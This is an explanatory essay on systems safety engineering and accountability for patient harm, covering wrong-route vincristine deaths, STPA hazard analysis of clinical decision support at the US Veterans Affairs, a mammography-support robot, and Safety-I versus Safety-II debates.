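# Systems safety engineering and accountability for harm in healthcare, including decisions made with AI

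## Systems safety and the question of who answers for harm

Systems safety engineering treats safety as a property of a whole system of people, tools, rules and organisations. Engineers developed it from the 1950s onwards for aircraft, missiles and other complex machinery, and since about 2000 health services have borrowed from it and from related research on human error. An investigator who takes this approach to a patient's death looks beyond the nurse or doctor most directly involved to the equipment on the ward, the number of staff on duty, the policies they worked under, and the managers and suppliers who made decisions about them.

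Patients and families who suffer harm usually want someone to answer for it, and professional regulators and criminal courts deal mostly with individuals. When the causes are spread across an organisation, it is not obvious who that should be.

A *socio-technical system* consists of people, technology, procedures and organisations that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. A report on health information technology by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, divides such a system into technology, people, process, organisation and external environment. The external environment includes regulators and accreditation bodies, so the system extends beyond the hospital.

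An *accident* is a loss that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The usual healthcare term is *adverse event*, an event or omission during care that injures a patient. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a pioneer of system safety, defines a *hazard* as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst conditions in the surroundings. As Dobbe (2022) points out in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, this definition limits attention to states the system should never be in, which gives designers something they can act on. The British Department of Health's *An organisation with a memory* (2000) defines a hazard more loosely as "anything that can cause harm", which would include ordinary equipment such as scalpels.

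Safety is an *emergent property*, meaning it arises from how the parts of a system interact rather than from any part alone. Nobody can tell whether a syringe is safe to use by examining it on its own, because its safety depends partly on what else in the room it will connect to.

### Removing a hazard and warning about it

Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors inject into a vein, often to treat leukaemia. If it is injected into the spine instead, it attacks the nervous system and almost always kills. Many patients who need vincristine also need spinal injections of another drug, methotrexate. For decades, syringes of both drugs had a Luer connector, which fits both intravenous lines and spinal needles. The hazard is a syringe of vincristine that fits a spinal needle. On most days it harms nobody, but it can lead to a death when combined with a poor handover or an inexperienced doctor.

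Manufacturers and hospitals relied on warnings. By 2000 vincristine's data sheet carried boxed warnings in three places, and ready-made syringes came in a wrapper stating that spinal injection was fatal. The Department of Health's expert group nevertheless found that misdirected spinal injections had killed or paralysed at least 13 people, usually children, since 1985. It set a target of no further cases by 2001. In January 2001 a young man at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham died after vincristine was injected into his spine. Toft (2001), in *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, attributed his death to a failure of the hospital's socio-technical system. *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* counted 17 such cases in the United States and 49 more worldwide in the medical literature between 1968 and 2007,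 nearly all of them fatal.

Wrong connections also happen with feeding tubes and breathing circuits. The US FDA's *Medical Device Connectors* explains why urging staff to be careful doesn't prevent them. Hospitals apply colour-coding, labels, tags and training inconsistently, and none of these measures physically stops anyone from joining the wrong tubes.

NRFit, a newer connector for spinal and epidural procedures, is shaped differently from Luer fittings, so a syringe made up for a vein will not attach to a needle in the spine. In *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024), NHS England's patient safety team instructed hospitals to complete the switch by 31 January 2025. A pharmacist could still draw the wrong drug into a spinal syringe, but the design no longer relies on a tired doctor reading a label correctly every time.

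Adoption has been slow. Ireland's health service, the HSE, issued its own alert, *Implementation of NRFit™* (2025), only in November 2025. *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026*, from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, still includes misconnections among the leading hazards. Once a safer connector exists, some of the responsibility for a wrong-route death arguably shifts from bedside staff to the people who write standards, buy equipment and set deadlines.

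### Why reliable parts can still harm a patient

A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. Safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. The two are easily confused, and Leveson, in *Safety-III*, regards this confusion as one of the most important for healthcare to clear up. She gives the example of a gun, which is both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, pointing away from the shooter. Fired in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable but is not safe.

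In a case that the National Academies analysed, a doctor used a hospital's prescribing software to order potassium chloride for an elderly patient with too little potassium in the blood. The on-screen headings that separated drips from injections were hard to see. A field labelled "Total Volume" referred to the size of the drip bag, but the doctor may have taken it to mean the total amount the patient would receive. She typed her intended limit into a comment box. The software could not interpret the comment, the nurse missed or misread it, and the patient received too much potassium.

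A second doctor then took over, checked the notes, the medication list and the laboratory results, and found no sign that the patient was already on potassium. The medication list did not display drips, and the results on screen dated from before the infusion. The second doctor ordered more, and the patient's potassium rose to a dangerous level, although no coding error had contributed.

The definition of a fault in such a case affects who must correct it. A vendor of electronic records told the National Academies' committee that a user error occurs when someone does not follow the software's documentation. By that definition, the doctor erred, her hospital should retrain her, and the vendor does not have to change anything for the next hospital. The committee rejected the definition because the software's design had made the mistake easy to make.

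Engineers can also build an acceptably safe system out of imperfect parts if one part catches the failures of another, as when a pharmacist queries a prescriber's mistake. As Dobbe puts it, Leveson's general lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

### From dominoes to Swiss cheese

The older approach explains an accident as a chain of events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of industrial safety, compared accidents to a row of falling dominoes. Investigators who follow this model trace causes back from the harm, one event at a time, until they reach a "root cause". The National Academies object that the choice of where to stop is essentially arbitrary. Investigators frequently stop at a human error and respond by telling people to be more careful.

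The sociologist Charles Perrow broke with this picture in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee or even recognise as they happen. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene before trouble spreads. Several small failures, each harmless alone, then combine into a large one. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

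The psychologist James Reason sat on the Department of Health's expert group, whose report sets out his contrast between two views of error. Under the *person approach*, managers attribute errors to forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and respond with discipline, more written procedures, or naming and shaming. Under the *system approach*, they assume that people are fallible and look for the conditions that provoke mistakes. Two observations favour the system approach: the best people can make the worst mistakes, and the same circumstances tend to produce similar errors whoever is on duty.

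In Reason's *Swiss cheese model*, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese between a hazard and a patient. Each slice has holes that open, close and move about. Some are made by *active failures*, the slips and rule-breaking of staff in direct contact with the patient. Others are made by *latent conditions*, such as understaffing or poor equipment, which may result from decisions made years earlier that seemed sensible at the time. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. Aviation has many layers of defence, but the expert group observed that in surgery there may be little except the surgeon's skill to prevent the scalpel from cutting the wrong nerve.

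The group's main illustration was another vincristine death, a boy's in 1997. He had eaten before his anaesthetic, which pushed his treatment from the morning to the afternoon. The cancer ward had no free bed, so he lay on a general ward whose staff did not know the hospital's rule that vincristine and methotrexate had to be delivered separately. A housekeeper brought both drugs together and told staff that both were to go to the operating theatre. The doctor who should have given the spinal injection had the afternoon off and did not hand over in person. A senior cancer registrar could not leave another ward and assured the anaesthetist in reply that the procedure was straightforward. The anaesthetist, who had never given chemotherapy, injected the methotrexate into a vein and the vincristine into the spine. The boy died five days later.

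Mannion and Braithwaite (2017) object in *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* that this kind of thinking is still too simple. Investigators still trace harm through cause and effect to a defect they can find and fix, except that the defect is now further from the bedside. Wards run on workarounds and informal adjustments that no such diagram captures. The objection has some force against the way hospitals use the model. It has less force against the more modest point, supported by the 1997 case, that disciplining the anaesthetist would have left the bed shortage, the unknown rule and the missing handover unchanged.

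### What healthcare adopted, and how much harm has fallen

Two official reports brought these ideas into health policy. In *To Err is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and argued that good people were working in bad systems. A year later, the Department of Health's group estimated that about 850,000 adverse events occurred in NHS hospitals each year, around one for every ten admissions. It extrapolated this rough figure from a pilot study of 1,011 admissions and gave a range of 300,000 to 1.4 million. The group criticised a "blame culture" that led staff to hide mistakes, but still thought it right to hold individuals accountable in cases of gross negligence, recklessness or crime.

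Some kinds of harm have become much less common since then. The best example is bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. Clinicians once thought these infections were unpreventable, but US rates have dropped by more than 80% (Bates, Lee and Mossburg, 2025, *Are We Safer Today?*).

The overall trend is much harder to establish. The Harvard study behind *To Err is Human* found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions. A study of Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 found them in 23.6%, and classified a little under a quarter of the events as preventable. The higher figure does not show that care became more dangerous, because the newer study searched electronic records for signs of trouble, which finds far more harm than reading paper charts. Bates and colleagues rule out any direct comparison.

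The most recent US national figures are encouraging. Among hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, the share with at least one adverse event fell from 7.1% in 2021 to 5.2% in 2023. The number of events per 1,000 discharges fell from 83.1 to 59.4, according to *Patient Safety Learning Labs Advance Research and Practice*, a bulletin from the federal agency for healthcare quality (AHRQ). But these counts include harm that no one could have prevented, and they start in a pandemic year, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. The hospitals' own trade body, the AHA (2025), also reports that infections fell between late 2019 and mid-2025.

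Results elsewhere are mixed. *Healthcare Priorities for Surgical Care in Canada* reports that one hospital patient in 17 suffered an adverse event in 2022–23, a rise of 13% since 2014–15. Imperial College London's *Global State of Patient Safety 2025* reports a continuing long-term decline in deaths from treatable conditions, but those deaths depend on much besides safety, and data from poorer countries are badly incomplete. ASPE's *Environmental Scan on Targeting Improvements in Patient Safety Through Alternative Payment Models* (2026), a review for the US health department, describes progress since 1999 as slow and in some cases stalled.

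No one has measured preventable harm consistently since 1999, so no one can say by what percentage it has fallen. Critics disagree about why progress has been disappointing. Leveson blames piecemeal reforms that focused on individual clinicians and did not address the larger system. Mannion and Braithwaite, who wrote in 2017 that harm had remained at about 10% of patients, blame a crude version of systems thinking. Slow progress is consistent with both explanations, so it does not by itself show which remedy would work better.

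### Accountability, blame, moral responsibility and liability

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and disputes about the systems approach often depend on which one a speaker has in mind.

*Accountability* means having to explain and answer for one's conduct, with or without punishment. A hospital's chief executive may owe a family a full account of a death that the executive had no direct part in. *Blame* means holding a person at fault for a harm. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty, and it often falls on an institution. The NHS, for example, paid out around £400 million on clinical negligence claims in 1998–99. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame for what they did. Colleagues, newspapers and courts can blame someone who does not deserve it.

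Criminal liability, blame and the duty to explain a death are separate questions. After the boy's death in 1997, the Crown charged doctors with manslaughter and later dropped the case. Dropping it did not determine whether the doctors deserved blame or what explanation the hospital owed his family.

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for moral responsibility, both dating back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance can excuse. The *control condition* requires that the person could govern what they did and was not simply compelled by circumstances. The *knowledge condition* requires that they understood, or should have understood, what they were doing and what might follow. The "should have understood" standard is important in medicine because ignorance is sometimes itself a failing.

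In the 1997 case, it is hard to identify anyone who clearly met both conditions. The anaesthetist had control of the syringe but no experience of the drugs. The cancer registrar knew the drugs but was on another ward and did not know that both drugs had gone to theatre. Whoever set the number of cancer beds could have changed one of the circumstances that led to the death, but had presumably never heard of the patient. One could conclude that nobody was responsible, but few bereaved parents would accept that, and a hospital that did would have little reason to change.

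The main schools of thought disagree about who should answer for harm, to whom, and for what, if the harm comes from the whole system. Leveson looks to the people and organizations whose job is to control each hazard. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, who study human performance, give priority to learning from everyday work and, in Dekker's case, to repairing the harm. Reason kept a place for judging individuals and devised tests of their conduct.

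## Safety as control: hazard analysis and assigned responsibility

Leveson argues that accidents happen because controls over hazards are inadequate. A control is anything that keeps behaviour within safe limits, such as a connector that fits only one kind of needle, a handover procedure or a regulator's inspection. After an accident, investigators should ask why the existing controls did not prevent it, rather than look for a root cause, which she thinks does not exist, or for someone to blame, whether a nurse or a manager.

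She describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a required drug before surgery, and the patient came to harm. A conventional investigation would treat the nurse's omission as the root cause. But the nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no patient had been harmed. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it. Everyone involved thought someone else was giving it, and no procedure required anyone to check.

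### Controllers, feedback and mistaken beliefs

The model behind this view is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson published in 2004. It treats an organisation as a set of control loops. A *controller* is a person, group or piece of software that directs something else through *control actions*, such as a prescription, an instruction to staff or an on-screen alert. *Feedback*, such as a blood result or an incident report, shows what happened next. Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. In a person, this is a set of beliefs.

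People often make dangerous decisions that are sensible given what they believe. In *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues give the example of a manager who thinks staff are following a policy when they are not. The manager sees no reason to act, and only better feedback is likely to change that.

Control loops are arranged in layers. A doctor directs a patient's treatment, hospital managers set the staffing levels and policies under which the doctor works, and regulators and insurers constrain the managers. The *control structure* is the map of who directs whom or what, and what feedback each controller receives. Leveson and colleagues want controls to restrict only behaviour that leads to harm and to leave staff free to adapt in other ways.

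Feedback loops also explain why Leveson rejects simple chains of cause and effect. In some industries, government agencies and payers tried to promote safety by rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Staff hid minor incidents, so nobody investigated them or removed their causes, and serious accidents increased. An investigator who traced one of those accidents to a worker's mistake would miss the effect of the reward.

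### The steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for hazards before anyone is harmed, while a related method, CAST, is used to investigate harm that has already occurred. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient. Much of the VA's software uses rules that display an alert when a patient's record meets certain conditions.

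Analysts begin with the *losses* that stakeholders want to avoid. The VA study lists six, including death or serious injury to a patient, burnout among clinicians and unaffordable care. The analysts then identify the *hazards* that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the health software does not reflect the patient's condition accurately. They link every hazard to particular losses so that readers can see why a later finding matters. Each hazard implies a *constraint* that the system must meet to stay safe. In this example, the software must reflect the patient's condition accurately.

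Next, the analysts draw the control structure. At the VA, a clinical council of clinicians in one specialty reviews colleagues' requests for new rules. It passes the requests it supports to the health IT team, which decides whether each rule is technically feasible, then writes and maintains it. The software applies the rules and shows alerts to clinicians, who treat the patients. The diagram also includes the company that supplies the electronic record, hospital administrators, regulators, insurers and the bodies that set coding standards. The researchers concentrated on the IT team, the clinicians and the software so that they could finish within their contract.

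The analysts then ask when each control action would be unsafe. An *unsafe control action* is an action, or a failure to act, that creates a hazard in a particular context. For example, prescribing a drug is a normal part of a doctor's work, but it is unsafe if the patient is allergic to the drug. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and Thomas and colleagues found an example of each in the IT team's task of writing a rule.

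| How the action can be unsafe | Example from the VA study |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The team does not write a rule that it has accepted as feasible |
| The controller takes it when doing so creates a hazard | The team writes a rule whose logic does not match its clinical purpose |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team writes a rule before all the required approvals are in |
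| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The team stops before the rule's logic is complete |

Analysts write every unsafe control action in four parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself and the context. An example is "The health IT team does not fix a rule when the rule is broken". This format makes it harder to write findings such as "poor communication", which do not identify who needs to do what.

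Finally, the analysts construct *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. They look for problems in four places:

- The controller has good information but decides badly.
- The feedback is missing or wrong.
- The controller takes the right action, but it does not get through.
- The process under control does not respond as it should.

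In one case in the VA study, the IT team correctly accepts a request for a rule, but the list of sites that will receive it omits one hospital. Clinicians there never see the rule's alert, just as if the team had rejected the request.

### A broken alert that nobody reports

In one scenario in the VA study, the IT team does not fix a faulty rule because nobody has submitted a ticket to report it. Reporting is voluntary and depends on a clinician noticing the problem, which is especially difficult if the fault prevents an alert from appearing.

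*Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) examines how an alert rule in an electronic record could stop working. The record's internal code for a drug might change without anyone updating the rule that prompts clinicians to order a laboratory test for patients taking it. The IT team might think the update is someone else's job, believe that another group has already made it, or have more urgent work. When no alerts appear, the team may even assume that the rule is working as intended, because a broken rule can look the same as one that has had no reason to produce an alert.

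The conditions at the VA make this kind of fault hard to find. The department has about 4,000 rules and only three or four people to manage them. Its logs disappear after 30 days, so the team has difficulty diagnosing faults in older rules. No group is responsible for monitoring the data on how often clinicians override alerts. The recorded override rate is about 90%, but the software also counts an override when a clinician closes a purely informational alert whose only button is "OK". The rate therefore does not measure how often clinicians reject advice, and it is not clear evidence of alert fatigue.

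The most serious gap Thomas and colleagues found is that the rules have no clinical owner. Nobody is responsible for tracking changes in clinical guidelines that affect the rules, measuring how often the rules produce false alerts, or checking for unintended effects. Many groups at the VA assume the IT team does all of this, but assessing the rules' clinical performance is outside its remit. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced users informally do some of the work. The VA carefully records the reasons for each rule when approving it, but does not link that record to the rule once the rule is in use.

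Based on this scenario, the researchers recommend that the VA make someone formally responsible for monitoring and maintaining the rules, under an arrangement that survives staff turnover and reorganisation. They also recommend that it consider automated tools that link rules to clinical guidelines and drug codes, so that a change in either flags the rules it affects. The IT team should have enough staff to monitor existing rules as well as respond to tickets. With these changes, the VA would no longer have to rely on a busy clinician to notice a missing alert.

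Some of the hazards in the study arise when the system works as its designers intended. One rule automatically updates the weight that clinicians use to calculate drug doses whenever staff record a new measurement. This helps on inpatient wards, where doctors often forget to enter the dosing weight. Cancer specialists, however, need a fixed weight for a course of chemotherapy. If a patient is weighed at a primary care visit, the rule changes the figure, the treatment plan becomes inaccurate and staff have to review it by hand. Neither specialty can decide for the other, so someone has to choose between their needs.

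### Assigning responsibility before anyone is harmed

In their companion report to the VA study, Leveson and colleagues define a *safety management system* as the allocation of responsibility, authority and accountability for safety within an organisation. Responsibility is what a person has to ensure. Authority is the set of control actions the person can use to ensure it. Accountability relies on feedback channels, which let others see whether the person is meeting that responsibility.

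They want organisations to specify in advance who holds each of the three. "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is," they write. Groups can advise, but individuals should have final responsibility for decisions. One person at the top of the VA's health service should have overall responsibility for patient safety and report directly to the deputy undersecretary who runs the organisation. They oppose pushing safety decisions down to local units, which know their own work well but cannot see how it affects the rest of the system. The dosing-weight rule is an example of this problem. They also argue that the VA cannot hand responsibility for safety to its software supplier, because a commercial company's need for profit can conflict with safety.

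The same report suggests a policy of responding to adverse events with an analysis of causes and improvements "instead of blame and punishment". If staff depart from a written procedure, managers should find out why and revise the procedure accordingly, because staff may have had good reasons.

An organization can reduce blame while assigning responsibility more precisely, because blame is for a past harm, while an assigned responsibility is a duty that someone has from now on, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Assigning such duties matters partly because moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge. When a rule breaks unnoticed at the VA, it is hard to find anyone who had both the power to fix it and a way of knowing about it. An owner who is given authority over the rule and feedback about it meets both conditions, and can fairly be asked to explain what happened.

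Assigning an owner only works if that person has real authority and feedback. If the VA named one of its three or four IT staff as the owner of all 4,000 rules and changed nothing else, it would have someone to blame for the next broken alert but would be no more likely to find the fault. The recommendation on staffing is therefore as important as the one on ownership, but a hospital under financial pressure may be tempted to adopt only the one on ownership because it is cheaper.

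Leveson and colleagues are also not entirely consistent about individual accountability. They call it ineffective to assign accountability to a group, yet their list of improvements for the VA would make "specific clinical teams or solution groups" responsible for maintaining rules. Teams might be the only practical choice for thousands of rules across dozens of specialties, but using them could recreate the problem unless each team has a named lead. They also say much more about how an organisation should assign duties than about what it should do when someone knowingly neglects one. Clearer duties will make such neglect easier to identify, so the organisation will need to decide how to respond.

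### A robot in the mammography room

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to robots and clinical AI. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Radiographers cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation. The researchers estimate that tens of thousands of eligible women in the UK face substantial barriers to screening.

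The team mapped the procedure with radiographers, engineers and people with experience of limited mobility. For technical faults, they used an older analysis called SHARD, which considers what would happen if the system omitted a step, performed it unprompted, performed it early or late, or used a wrong value. They used STPA for people's actions. For example, a radiographer might approve the robot's planned movement without reviewing the safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable. The team also listed errors that could occur at any stage, including trusting the automation too much.

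Patients can also perform unsafe control actions, for instance by moving before the robot has returned to its resting position. Nobody would blame a patient for moving out of a painful position, but the analysis still records the movement as unsafe because the designers need to make sure it does not lead to an injury.

Stefanakos and colleagues found that many of the hazards came from bad timing or from misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from broken components. They turned these findings into design requirements. The X-ray must stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. The system must also show, at each stage, whether it or the radiographer is responsible for moving on to the next. This matters for accountability because a radiographer can hardly answer for a step she did not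 know she had to approve.

Extra confirmations may work less well in a busy clinic than in theory. To reach the next screen, clinicians in the VA study often had to sign off on alerts that required something impossible, so they lost trust in the alerts. A radiographer who confirms the same things dozens of times a day could develop a similar habit. The researchers worked from a model of the procedure and did not observe the robot in clinical use. They rated the severity of each hazard by judgement, and they present the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as evidence that the robot is safe.

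### How complete and repeatable the analyses are

If an organisation uses a hazard analysis to assign responsibilities, any hazard the analysts miss may be left with no one responsible for it. It therefore matters how much they miss and whether they would get the same results if they repeated the analysis. Thomas and colleagues state that their lists of unsafe control actions and scenarios are not exhaustive.

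The most direct test is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. It measured how consistent analysts were when they repeated their own work and how well their results matched a benchmark. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but its consistency and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme and Stanton), a comparable test of accident investigations by 30 expert analysts, also found weak to moderate results for CAST, although analysts agreed with one another more when using it than when using either of two rival methods.

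STPA did better in a smaller comparison, McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Of four methods applied to a hypothetical workplace, it identified the largest share of the benchmark risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But four analysts each applied a different method, so the one using STPA may simply have been the best analyst.

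What a hazard analysis finds also depends on the analyst. Harrington's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), which Leveson supervised, warns that analysts without expertise in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and procedures, may miss critical unsafe interactions. Harrington proposes a set of prompts for analysts to work through. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that when language models from five vendors carried out the analysis, their thoroughness also varied more than threefold.

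Defenders of STPA reply that it still finds more scenarios than the alternatives. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), analysts using STPA found every scenario that older methods had found, and many more, in all the comparisons made so far. In some of these comparisons, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only those using STPA identified its cause. This is better evidence than a long list of scenarios, because the analysts could not have worked backwards from the accident. However, the claim comes from the method's developers, and a count of additional scenarios does not show how many are realistic.

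Leveson and colleagues accept that hazard analysis "will not always be perfect". If harm occurs, they want investigators to find out why the analysis missed it and to improve the process. They point out that healthcare mostly relies on informal attempts to anticipate problems. At the VA, the MIT researchers found no effective hazard analysis of decision support by either the department or its supplier. In a 2016 survey that they cite, 93% of chief medical information officers reported a malfunction in their hospital's decision support. For an organisation without effective hazard analysis, even an inconsistent method could be a considerable improvement, though it would be unwise to treat a single analysis as complete.

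### What it costs and whether patients benefit

The best available figure for the amount of work involved comes from outside healthcare. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects whose early correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small amount of work, but it rests on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and a software company can usually correct a defect more easily than a hospital can change its staffing.

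Leveson and colleagues argue that prevention saves more than it costs and that most of their proposals would redirect existing resources. They acknowledge that a comprehensive safety information system, which would collect and share what an organisation knows about its hazards, is a large investment. The VA would also need more people to maintain its rules. The analysis may cost little compared with acting on its findings.

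None of this evidence shows that patients come to less harm. The VA study identifies ways decision support could fail, and VA experts judged them plausible, but it does not measure what happened to patients before or after any change. Leveson and colleagues say that demonstrations in radiotherapy, anaesthesia and other areas have proven that the new hazard analysis techniques are effective in healthcare. But the work they list consists largely of hazard analyses and investigations, which can show that analysts find problems but not that hospitals fix them or that fewer patients are injured.

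Leveson's main evidence on outcomes is aviation, where accident rates have fallen dramatically. She attributes this to an approach that covers the whole air transport system, including its organisations and regulators as well as its aircraft. The record supports systematic safety engineering in general, but it is much weaker evidence for STPA, because by her own account the industry used older techniques for most of that period and the newer ones have only recently become common. Hospitals also have fewer safe alternatives, since an airline can usually cancel a flight if conditions are dangerous, while leaving a patient untreated may be as dangerous as a risky treatment.

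The VA could provide better evidence. It is moving its hospitals to a new electronic record in stages, so it could introduce rule owners and automated monitoring at some sites before others. Researchers could then plant harmless test faults in the rules and compare how long staff at each site took to find them. The case for assigning responsibility this way would be much weaker if the sites with owners were no faster. Even if they were faster, researchers would still need to check whether fewer patients suffered harm as a result.

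## Safety as adaptation: learning from everyday work and repairing harm

A control structure shows how an organisation intends to control a hazard. Staff rarely work exactly as a diagram or written procedure prescribes, and a second group of systems researchers thinks safety depends largely on how staff adapt. These researchers study ordinary shifts as well as accidents. After a patient is harmed, some of them also want the hospital to ask what the people involved need before asking what anyone deserves.

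### Drift towards the boundary

Both systems views owe a lot to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures work as movement within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure. Staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures push work towards unsafe performance. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while the organisation keeps them going.

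Layers of defence make this drift harder to notice. If a nurse skips a double check and a later check still works, nothing bad happens and the shortcut starts to look normal. How dangerous it is depends on which shortcuts other people are taking, which the nurse usually can't see.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, passenger managers had allowed too many passengers on board, and operations managers had put the crew under time pressure. All of them were trying to do their own jobs cost-effectively, and none could see the whole situation. Rasmussen argues that without the final mistake in such a case, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

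He also explains why it is easy to find someone to blame after an accident. In practice nobody follows every rule exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by "working to rule". Investigators can therefore usually find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and that person is likely to be punished.

Healthcare shows signs of the same drift. Leveson describes how American hospitals, under pressure to cut costs, have moved increasingly complex operations into outpatient units. They added safeguards, such as minimum staffing ratios, a pause for checks before each procedure and a requirement to involve specialists. But the safeguards cost money and slow the work, so doctors and nurses often waive them. Outpatient units also close at a fixed hour, which can lead staff to rush the last procedures of the day or send patients home too early.

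Rasmussen based his account partly on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Those organisations all had accidents, so the reports can't show how many others drift in the same way without having one. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the account is coherent, but it is not evidence about real hospitals.

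Rasmussen argued that simply adding a safety margin may not help, because people adapt and use it up. He thought it more promising to make the boundaries of safe work visible and let staff practise coping near them. He also called risk management a control task, an idea central to Leveson's work. The rival school of *resilience engineering* studies how organisations keep functioning under strain. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) traces it partly to Rasmussen as well.

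### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, wrote *From Safety-I to Safety-II* with Wears and Braithwaite (2015). They call the approach that they think dominates patient safety *Safety-I*. It defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who take this approach look for whatever failed, then fix it or add a barrier against it. *Safety-II* defines safety as a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right.

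The two approaches also explain success differently. Under Safety-I, care goes well when everyone follows the procedure and badly when a person or a machine malfunctions. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that good and bad outcomes both come from the adjustments staff make all day.

*Work as imagined* is what managers, regulators and guideline writers believe happens on a ward, and *work as done* is what actually happens. They differ partly because no one could apply every guideline and policy and still have time for patients. Hollnagel (2017) cites a finding that emergency surgery for a broken hip involves about 75 guidelines and policies, and some public health systems nominally have more than 2,000 policies in force. Clinicians also work with too little time, equipment or information, so they adjust what they do. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough, which is why most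 care goes well. Occasionally, several of them combine unexpectedly and harm a patient.

Leveson's example of the nurse who did not give a drug before surgery fits this account well, because the nurse was following a routine that had caused no harm in similar cases. An investigator following Hollnagel would first find out how handovers on that ward normally worked, then ask why the usual routine caused harm this time.

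Some causes don't last long enough for an investigator to find them. Hollnagel and colleagues give the examples of a nurse with a headache and two departments quarrelling over resources that day. A hospital can't eliminate headaches, but if it understands how staff normally cope, it may be able to manage the conditions in which a headache matters.

They also point out that Safety-I is awkward to measure. A hospital with no adverse events would have nothing to count, so its managers would struggle to show that their safety spending had achieved anything. Everyday work provides far more material, because care goes well much more often than it goes badly.

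Hollnagel and colleagues want hospitals to keep their existing methods. They accept that most adverse events are simple enough for familiar techniques, and they call the two approaches complementary. However, a host of the podcast The Safety of Work notes that Hollnagel's book on the subject directly describes Safety-I as obsolete.

### Safety-II in hospitals

The best-known method for studying everyday work is Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts list the functions a piece of work requires, describe how each one varies in practice, and look for ways the variations could reinforce one another. When studying blood transfusion, for example, they might ask how staff label samples when the ward is busy, and how that affects the laboratory.

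Sujan, Pickup, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, examined five uses of the method in healthcare. They found that gaps in the guidance on how to apply it can discourage people from trying it or lead to misuse and disappointing results. Their work led to better guidance for future analysts, but it did not demonstrate that patients were treated more safely.

Most studies of everyday clinical work share this limitation. They describe the work, but researchers are still working out how to turn the descriptions into improvements and how to tell whether the improvements help. *From HRO to HRE* (2026) reports growing interest in newer approaches to safety but finds that recent action plans still do not put them into practice. For now, the case for Safety-II in healthcare rests more on argument than on results.

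### Repairing harm

Dekker applies similar ideas to the period after an accident. He wants investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, and Leveson agrees, crediting him with the point. The nurse's omission made sense because she had never needed to give the drug before and nobody had told her that this operation was different. Knowing this helps the hospital prevent a repeat, but it doesn't determine what the hospital owes the patient.

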